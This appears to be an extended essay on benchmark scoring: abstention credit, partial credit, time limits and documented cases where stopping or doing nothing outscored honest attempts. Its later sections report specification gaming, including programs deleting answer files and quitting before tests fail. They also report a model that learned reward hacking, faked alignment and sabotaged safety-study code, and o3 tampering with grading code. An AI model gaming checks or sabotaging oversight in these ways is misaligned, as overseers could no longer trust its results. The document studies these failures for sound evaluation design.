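Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench probably rewards a flawed answer more than an admission of uncertainty, because an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors can score 5 or 6.

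The team's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the rule matters. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but a penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining more often rather than from knowing less.

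In another experiment, the team had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The net score below is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

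A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who looked at the net score would adopt it for all of them.

The net score isn't right for every use either, because a wrong guess about the capacity of a lift does more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A penalty of 3 points per error sets the confidence threshold for answering at 75%, and so does 75% credit for abstaining with no penalty. Asking the same question under different rules can then test whether a model adjusts its caution to the stakes. As they acknowledge, though, real users rarely state a threshold.

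*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, that is built on the net score. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a partly correct answer or an abstention 0. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right.

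The current version has 3,000 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*) with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point.

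The hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. However, lowering the rate doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

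Abstention also affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that abstained on every question would get the full 5%. Combining the two measures makes the attempt threshold depend on the model's other answers. For a model that has abstained on everything so far, an attempt raises the expected index score if the chance of success is above one third. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, the threshold is two thirds.

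### Training a model to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reward for abstaining changes behaviour as the threshold predicts. They trained small language models to answer factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The results below are for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG benchmark, with access to retrieved documents. The thresholds come from the formula above.

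| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the formula predicts, the model abstains more when the threshold rises, so it makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 halved the errors and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced the error rate by only another 3.6 points and lowered accuracy by another 6.1 points.

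The training algorithm helps explain this. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An abstention scores 0, which is above average when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and below average when it has fewer. The model therefore learns to abstain on the questions it usually gets wrong.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judge the results by the net score, which also gives abstentions 0. If the evaluation gave half credit for abstaining, the model trained with half credit would come first, with 51.6 points against 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward controls how often a model abstains, but the best rate depends on how much an error harms the user.

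In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward that should in theory teach a model never to answer. A response earned 1 if it contradicted none of the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earned as much as a correct answer. Yet the trained model, based on Qwen3-8B, kept answering questions. Its share of wrong answers on short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and its accuracy held up when it was told to give its best guess. Much of this is probably because the training penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and because Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. With longer or less constrained training, the model might well have learned to abstain on every question.

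### The risk of rewarding refusal to do hard work

The main objection to giving credit for abstaining is that an agent can use it to avoid difficult tasks. The objection is weaker for factual questions, where a model without tools either remembers the answer or doesn't. On a long task, effort can raise the chance of success. An agent may have a 40% chance of fixing a bug when it first reads the report and an 80% chance after an hour of investigation. If declining earns half credit, a short-sighted agent declines before it investigates. In training, it would then rarely succeed at such tasks, so it would have little chance to learn that investigating is worthwhile.

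Some evidence supports this worry. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed before the training. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. R-Tuning uses examples instead of a reward, so the result doesn't show that abstention credit has the same effect. The model trained with a reward of 0 abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

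Under a net score, a model that declines everything scores 0, so it loses to any model that is right more often than wrong. The net score therefore discourages blanket abstention only if such models exist. When AA-Omniscience was new, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36, because only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it rare in practice, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. That is reassuring about models that weren't optimised for the benchmark, but much less so about models that are. At higher penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models tested by Kalai and colleagues scored below zero without the consistency check, so always abstaining would have beaten them.

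Kalai and colleagues suggest testing the same model with several penalties for wrong answers, including zero. A model that declines to answer out of caution should start answering when the penalty is zero. If it still declines, the penalty wasn't the reason.

A better test for agents mixes possible and impossible tasks. CAR-bench, which tests assistants in cars, has 100 ordinary tasks and 100 impossible ones. The impossible tasks are ordinary ones with a necessary tool, setting or piece of information removed. For example, the user asks the agent to open the sunroof, which requires opening the sunshade first, but the tool for the sunshade is missing. The agent passes only if it admits that it can't do what the user asked, and it fails if it says the same on the ordinary version.

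An agent that declined everything would fail all the ordinary tasks and probably pass all the impossible ones. An evaluator should report the two groups separately or, better, give credit only when an agent handles both versions of a task correctly. Handling both is difficult. The best results on CAR-bench are 80% on ordinary tasks and 60% on impossible ones, counting only tasks that an agent passed in all three runs. Requiring an agent to say that it can't do an impossible task also stops a crashed agent from getting credit by accident. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that does nothing passes some tasks.

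Some benchmarks rely on instructions instead. AA-Briefcase, a set of business projects from Artificial Analysis, gives agents a tool for abandoning impossible tasks and tells them, "Do not use it to escape difficulty." A cooperative agent may follow an instruction like this, but the instruction doesn't change what an agent could gain by ignoring it.

### Partial credit for unfinished work

An evaluator can grade whatever the agent had done when its run was cut off, instead of giving every cut-off run the same score. This is the "while on treatment" strategy. Artificial Analysis uses it for FrontierCode 2.0, which asks agents to change real software projects. If an agent reaches the time limit, the grader scores the code as the agent left it, using a weighted set of criteria.

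Partial credit distinguishes an agent that had nearly finished from one that had barely begun, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A completes 50 of 100 tasks and passes no checks on the rest, while agent B completes 30 and passes 60% of the checks on each of the other 70. With partial credit, B leads 72% to 50%. If only complete work counts, A leads 50% to 30%. The choice should depend on whether someone can use the unfinished work. For example, a report with eight of its ten sections may be valuable, but a login page that still accepts empty passwords isn't.

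GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, reports the share of attempts that meet every criterion as its main score and the average share of criteria met as its secondary score. Artificial Analysis scores errors and missing attempts as zero and always divides by the same 500 attempts.

Partial credit also creates an incentive to stop early, because the credit that an agent has already earned acts like *d* in the formula. Suppose an agent has earned 0.8 and could try for the full point, but a failed attempt would break some of its work and leave it with 0.5. Continuing raises its expected score only if the chance of success is above (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 60%. An agent can reduce this risk by saving a working copy before it continues. The evaluator can reduce the incentive to do only the easy parts by making some criteria compulsory. In FrontierCode, failing any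 of these "blocking" checks sets the score to zero.

### When zero is the best score

Scoring a run with no result as zero usually gives an agent the worst possible result on a capability benchmark but the best possible result on a count of harmful acts. Suppose agent X finishes 90 of 100 tasks and does something harmful in 9 of them. Agent Y crashes at the start of 80 tasks, finishes the other 20, and does something harmful in 4 of those. Y has fewer harmful acts, but it causes harm in 20% of the runs it finishes, compared with 10% for X. If a developer fixed the crashes, Y could easily become the more dangerous agent.

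Dividing by the number of finished runs helps in this example but is a poor general rule, because an agent can do harm before it crashes or declines. Masters and colleagues found a related problem when they reanalysed data from GAP, a study of safety in tool use. Of the responses that GAP had certified as safe, 20.6% included forbidden tool calls. An evaluator should therefore check every action in a run, however the run ended.

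AutomationBench-AA separates an incapable agent from a safe one by measuring useful work and damage in the same task. It gives agents 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Some checks are objectives, which the agent must make true, and others are guardrails, which start out true and which the agent must not break. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but meets no objectives, so it scores zero. An agent that breaks any guardrail also scores zero for that task.

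This design removes the reward for inactivity, but it scores damage no lower than inactivity. In the formula, *c* and *d* are both zero, so the threshold is zero. An agent with a 5% chance of meeting the objectives and a 95% chance of breaking a guardrail would still raise its expected score by going ahead. If the designers scored a broken guardrail below zero, such reckless attempts would no longer be worthwhile, but an idle agent would then outscore a careless one. For a safety decision, it is better to publish separately how often the agent met the objectives and how often it broke a guardrail. AutomationBench-AA mainly tests office work, so a good result wouldn't show how an agent responds to a request to cause serious harm.

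The direction of the metric also matters when a language model acts as the judge and the scoring code can't read its reply. Masters and colleagues found that OpenAI Evals replaces some invalid replies with a fixed score, while Inspect AI, a testing library from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, reports the error by default. Suppose a judge rates quality from 1 to 10, and the code substitutes 5 for any reply it can't read. An answer that deserves a 2 then gains three points if it causes the judge to give an unreadable reply. If this happens to 5% of answers, the average rises by 0.15 points.

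On a harm scale, a substitute score of zero would record cases with unreadable verdicts as harmless. A judge model might well decline to rate the most harmful transcripts, so the worst behaviour could receive the best score. The evaluator should first ask the judge again. GDP.pdf accepts a grading only when it has a verdict on every criterion. If the reply is still unreadable, the cautious default is the lowest score for quality and the highest for harm until a person has checked the case.

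## Documented cases in which not finishing scored best

Researchers have recorded many cases in which a run that accomplished nothing, or stopped partway, scored better than an honest attempt. In most of them, a learning system found the behaviour by itself. These systems include evolutionary algorithms, which randomly change a population of programs and copy the ones that score best. In other cases, researchers built an agent to demonstrate a weakness, or competitors exploited a weakness to gain points.

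| Task | What happened instead of finishing | Score | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline requests | The agent returned nothing | 38%, against 35% for a GPT-4o agent | Researchers, as a demonstration |
| Test of self-copying programs | The programs stopped copying themselves | Passed | Learning system |
| Repairing a sorting program | The program returned an empty list | Passed | Learning system |
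| Matching target files | A program deleted the files | Perfect | Learning system |
| Coding tasks | The program quit before the tests could fail | Passed | Learning system, after hints |
| Tetris | The program paused the game for good | Never lost | Search program |
| Boat race | The boat circled and never finished | 20% above human players | Learning system |
| Braking an aircraft | The force calculation overflowed | Nearly perfect | Learning system |
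| Five-in-a-row | The opponent crashed | Won | Learning system |
| CARLA driving routes | The car stopped after 1.5 km | 5.10 points instead of 0.96 | Competition entrants |

### Doing nothing

τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark in which agents talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests and leave the database unchanged. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that never replies also passes these tasks.

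In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks, the same share as are impossible, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Only 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks are impossible, so doing nothing scores low there.

The silent agent gets all its points from impossible requests, so these scores don't mean that silence is more useful to a customer than the GPT-4o agent. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests would have made the problem obvious. With a pooled score, an agent that never recognised an impossible request would have to solve 61% of the possible ones (38/62) to match the silent agent. An agent that can't tell which requests are impossible therefore gains by staying silent whenever its chance of passing is below 38%.

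The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, uses two checks on airline and retail tasks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). The database must be correct, and the agent must have told the user all the essential information, such as the relevant policy. A silent agent therefore fails any task that lists information to communicate, but it could still pass a task with an impossible request if none is listed. The original τ-bench already had a version of the second check, which searched replies for required text on some tasks.

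The correct answer to some WebArena tasks is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these tasks accepted an empty reply. Requiring the agent to state that no answer exists would prevent this.

A much older case shows that learning systems can find this kind of weakness unaided. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. One of them, Charles Ofria, worked with small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. To study how they cope with harmful mutations, he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent.

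Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. A program that made no copies was no faster than its parent, so it passed the test.

Ofria then randomised the test inputs, which helped but wasn't enough. Some programs began to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked better because a program could no longer escape removal by copying slowly only during a test.

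### Checks that never ran

Many tests fail a result only if they detect an error in it, so an empty result can pass.

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software by changing a program at random and favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues recount that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught this.

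In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave a perfect score when it found no file, so the deletion raised every program's score. Researchers dealt with such cases by changing the scoring function or forbidding the behaviour. A more general safeguard is to keep the answers where the programs can't change them, and to stop the evaluation if they are missing.

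Language models can exploit a similar weakness in coding tests. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero normally means that nothing went wrong. Some test systems treat zero as a pass, so code can pass by quitting with a zero as soon as a test calls it, before any check can fail. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models trained on coding tasks with such loopholes, includes an example where the task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, and the function given does nothing except quit.

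In November 2025, Anthropic studied models that learned tricks of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and began to pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it tried to sabotage the work.

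Because the model received hints, the experiment shows what happens when training rewards a known loophole, and is much weaker evidence that a model would find the loophole unaided. Anthropic greatly reduced the other bad behaviour by telling the model during training that such cheating was allowed. This leaves the loophole open. To close it, a test system should record a pass only if it has a result for every expected test.

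Benchmark designers sometimes turn checks off deliberately. CAR-bench, the test of in-car assistants, scores ordinary tasks on several components, and a task passes only if every applicable component has full marks. On its impossible tasks, four of the six components don't apply:

- whether the car ends up in the correct state
- whether the agent made any unexpected changes along the way
- whether the agent gathered the necessary information
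- whether the agent followed the policies

When a rule requires full marks on every component, leaving one out has the same effect as giving it full marks. The two remaining components are whether the agent's tool calls were valid and whether it admitted that it couldn't do what the user asked. An agent that calls no tools can't make an invalid call, so one that declines everything would probably pass all the impossible tasks. An agent could also open all the windows for no reason and still pass, as long as it then admitted that it couldn't open the sunroof.

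In the benchmark's third type of task, the agent must clear up an ambiguous request. An agent that declined every task would average about 33% across the three types, compared with 58% for the best model. The designers could protect the impossible tasks by checking that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have.

Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an agent that Hao Wang and four colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, to exploit scoring systems. Without solving a single task, it scored 100%, or very nearly, on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The team's main explanation is that the benchmarks don't isolate the agent from the system that grades it. Because the researchers designed the agent for this purpose, its scores show how vulnerable the benchmarks are, but not how often ordinary agents exploit them.

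### Avoiding the end

A program that is penalized for losing a game, but not for leaving it unfinished, can gain by making sure the game never ends. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to work out which values in the console's memory tended to rise, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It was bad at Tetris, and when the next piece was about to end the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Pausing would no longer help if any game still paused after a fixed time counted as a loss.

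Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers capped the processor time a program could use, to prevent endless runs, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reaches the cap. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped it.

In other cases an agent avoids the end because it can keep collecting points. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

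OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems race. By score alone, the agent was better than a human at racing, although it didn't finish the course. In the post, OpenAI suggests that human demonstrations or feedback might prevent such behaviour, but reports no change to the game's scoring. A simpler measure for a racing benchmark would be the share of races finished, and then the finishing time.

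The layout of the course also mattered. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection of such cases, points out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in different places or there had been no lagoon. To find the exploit, a designer therefore has to read the scoring rule and also look for places where an agent can earn the same points repeatedly.

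Dharna and colleagues describe the same problem in two other games. The goal of NetHack is to bring an amulet back from the bottom of a dungeon. This is so difficult that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters. In the battle game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again.

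Other StarCraft agents won without fighting the battle themselves. They ran out of the area in which the learning system controlled them, and the game's built-in program took over and fought competently. Their rewards rose steadily, which the researchers took for normal progress until they watched what the agents did. The researchers then changed what happens at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Because the battle ended with a gradable result, a search for unfinished runs would have missed the exploit.

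### Errors that look like success

A computer reserves a fixed amount of space for each number, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls how hard the system brakes. A good design stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

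Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the algorithm found nearly perfect designs almost at once. They produced forces so large that the calculation rolled over to zero, and Lehman and colleagues explain that zero force earned a perfect score because it implied no stress. The designs would have been disastrous in real use. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good for such a hard problem, and he later helped develop ways to find software bugs with evolutionary algorithms. The direct remedy in a scoring system is to treat values outside the possible range as errors and give them the worst score.

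Treating errors as failures can also create an exploit when two programs compete. In the same year, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the new position, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

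Counting a crash as a failure is the safer rule for an agent working alone, but in a contest it rewards anyone who can make an opponent crash. Organisers could limit the size of moves, or replay a game when a program crashes after its opponent makes an unusual move.

A scoring system can also count an interrupted action as completed. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The agent received a reward when a new item appeared in its inventory. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player selects an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory too soon, the item appears without being made. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it.

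The agent learned to do this and collected the reward without spending any materials. But it needed a real crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, and the researchers believed the trick was the main reason it never got that far. An exploit can therefore raise the reward for one step while reducing what the agent can earn later. The problem didn't occur when the researchers started from a model trained only on the opening minutes of human games, in which players almost always make a crafting table properly. Checking whether the agent could use the item would have been a more direct solution.

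### Stopping early on CARLA

CARLA is a simulator for self-driving cars with a public leaderboard. For each route, a car's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives a factor for each type of infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The penalty is the product of these factors, so hitting two pedestrians cuts the score to a quarter.

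Suppose a car has driven 60% of a route without an infraction. If it stops there, it scores 60. If it completes the route but hits one pedestrian, it scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. The car can end the route by standing still, because CARLA stops a route after 180 simulated seconds without any action and scores the part driven.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated the best place to stop. Let *L* be the length of the route in kilometres, *x* the fraction that the car completes, and *I* the factor by which infractions reduce its score in an average kilometre. The expected score is roughly

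100 × *x* × *I*^(*xL*)

The first part rises in proportion to the distance, while the penalty shrinks exponentially. The score peaks where the distance driven, *xL*, equals 1/ln(1/*I*) kilometres. The team estimated *I* at 0.43 for its own car, which puts the peak at 1.18 km. This distance does not depend on the length of the route, so the same car scores best by stopping after 1.18 km on a 10 km route or a 100 km one.

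Even a much better car could score higher by stopping early. On the team's routes, which average about 10 km in this calculation, this is true whenever *I* is below 0.907. A car with no other infractions would reach that level by hitting a pedestrian about once every seven kilometres.

The team programmed its car to stop after 1.5 km, allowing for some error in the estimates. On CARLA's public validation routes, stopping early cut the average share of the route completed from 68.5% to 11.5% and raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the car didn't drive any better. In the 2024 CARLA Challenge, the team came first in one track and second in the other.

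Zimmerlin and colleagues believe that all the good entries stopped early, either deliberately or in effect, since none completed more than 18.1% of its routes on average. This is weak evidence about any particular rival, because a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route. But CARLA, which organised the competition, announced that participants had worked out the advantage of stopping and were now trying to find "the best possible moment to stop".

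In March 2025 the organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard introduced version 2.1, which keeps the routes but changes the penalty. Each infraction now adds a fixed amount to a total, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for hitting another vehicle. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the score as the percentage of the route completed divided by one plus that total.

| Route | Score in version 2.0 | Score in version 2.1 |
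|---|---|---|
| 60% completed, no infractions | 60 | 60 |
| 100% completed, one pedestrian hit | 50 | 50 |
| 60% completed, three pedestrians hit | 7.5 | 15 |
| 100% completed, five pedestrians hit | 3.1 | 16.7 |

The last two rows describe a car that hits pedestrians at a steady rate. Under the old rule it scores more by stopping at 60%, and under the new rule it scores more by finishing. Finishing scores more under the new rule for any steady rate of infractions, because each additional infraction takes away less than the one before. The change therefore removes the incentive to stop early that shaped the 2024 competition.

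It doesn't remove the incentive in every case. The first two rows are the same under both rules, so a car with a clean record still gains by stopping if it is likely to hit a pedestrian later. Avoiding one collision with another vehicle is also enough to make stopping worthwhile, since that collision would reduce the score for a full route to 58.8. A good driving system that could recognise a dangerous junction ahead might still score best by parking in front of it, so CARLA's statement that early stopping "will no longer be valid" is too strong.

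Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, which multiplies the completed percentage by *I*, the penalty per kilometre. On a 10 km route, a car that finishes after hitting one pedestrian would then score 100 × 0.5^(1/10), or about 93, compared with 60 for stopping. But hitting a pedestrian would lower the score by only seven points. The team suggests harsher factors to offset this. With the factor of 0.1 that it used in its own test, the score would be 79, and a car that had driven 90% of the route cleanly would again score higher by stopping than by hitting a pedestrian and finishing.

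Shorter routes would also help. Bench2Drive, another benchmark that uses CARLA, has routes of about 150 metres. A car with the team's infraction rate would score best on average by stopping after 1.18 km, so on a route this short it would do best to finish. But short routes can't test whether a car can drive ten kilometres without an accident.

### How much of this was deliberate

In most of these cases, the score depended on signs of failure, such as a changed database, a failed check, a large force or a collision, and a run that did little or stopped early produced few of them. In the boat race and similar games, the metric instead gave points for activity that didn't lead to the end of the game. In both groups, not finishing scored higher than the agent could expect from an honest attempt, which is the condition set by the attempt threshold.

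The cases differ much more in intent. An evolutionary algorithm only copies what scores well, so the programs that deleted files or stopped copying themselves had no plan to deceive anyone, and neither did the game-playing agents. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". These cases are good evidence that optimisation finds weaknesses in scoring rules even when nothing in the system understands the rules.

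The clearest case of deliberately leaving a run unfinished to get a better score was a human decision. Zimmerlin's team knew why stopping would raise its score and programmed its car to stop. The rules allowed this, and the team published the method along with a proposal to end the practice, so calling it cheating would be unfair. It still made the leaderboard a worse guide to which car drives best.

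Language models are harder to judge because they can know what a test is for. The models in Anthropic's study had hints about the loopholes, so they presumably had some idea that they were cheating. Buntz also mentions that in 2025 the evaluation group METR found models such as OpenAI's o3 tampering with their grading code in every run on certain tasks where the scoring function was visible. Tampering with a grader is a more active strategy than failing to finish. None of the cases here involves a language-model agent that stalled or crashed on a public benchmark to raise its score. That would be hard to prove, since a deliberate stall can look the same in a log as an ordinary timeout.

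These cases don't show how common the problem is. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and people are unlikely to submit stories about scoring rules that worked. Training records better show how many faults a scoring system can contain. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers audited their environments beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. The fixes addressed many kinds of fault, including leaked answers and broken tasks, and probably only some involved unfinished runs.

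## Setting the time and token limit

Because a success rate is only one point on a curve of success against budget, the choice of limit can determine which of two agents ranks first. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks:

| Limit per task | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 48% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 70% |

Agent A works fast but gets stuck on hard tasks. Agent B spends longer planning and testing but eventually solves more tasks. A leads by 8 points under a 30-minute limit, B overtakes it somewhere between 30 minutes and two hours, and B leads by 20 points under an eight-hour limit. Both rankings are correct for their limits, but each developer has a reason to argue for the limit that favors its own agent.

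Time limits may also help explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard. When the research organisation Transluce reran the benchmark, the gap was 11.4 points. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to timeouts, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to start slow processes, such as training a model or cracking a password, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points.

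That lead doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex would win under a longer limit, because the lead excludes the tasks that were cut off. Finding out would require a rerun with more time.

### The Terminal-Bench timeout dispute

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted its agent OB-1 to Terminal-Bench with a score that seemed to put it first. Each task had its own time limit, five minutes for most. OpenBlock had replaced these limits with a flat 30 minutes, which gave OB-1 more time on 75 tasks, less on 3 and the same on 2.

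The organisers took down the score and asked for a new run, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). They believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith and hadn't realised that the change made its score incomparable with the others. They announced this on 9 September, and by the next day OpenBlock had resubmitted with the correct limits and OB-1 was again the highest-scoring agent. OB-1 therefore didn't need the extra time to come first. The announcement gives neither score, so we can't tell how many points the extra time added.

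Terminal-Bench's organisers later became stricter. In a statement about the version 2.0 leaderboard, they define cheating as altering the benchmark in a way that helps the submitter's agent, and promise to remove such entries immediately. They list OB-1's timeouts as an example, along with OpenBlock's claim that it hadn't known the rule. They also list a more serious case, in which OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. OpenBlock apologised publicly for that.

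Harbor, the program that runs Terminal-Bench, now enforces part of the rule by checking each entry before a person reviews it. According to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, which covers version 2.1, the check normally rejects entries with custom timeouts or computing resources.

Terminal-Bench has also changed the limit itself, to a flat eight hours in version 4.0. It treats any change to an agent's resources as making scores incomparable with earlier ones, so such a change requires a new first digit in the version number and a rerun of the affected trials. A new second digit means only that graders have changed, so version 4.1, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, should also have the eight-hour limit.

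### How much a larger budget adds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has measured success curves for many models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. On the five public benchmarks, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

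One set of long runs was enough to draw each curve. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the score of the best answer and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens used when the agent first submitted it. The success rate at a budget of *t* tokens is then

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × (sum of *s*ᵢ over all runs with *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*)

where *N* is the number of runs. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens therefore counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. This shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which is doubtful if it knows the budget and paces itself.

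The curve also can't fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from agents that received no feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks.

The table compares the usual budget on each public benchmark with the largest budget tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the upper end. The gains are averages over six models. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

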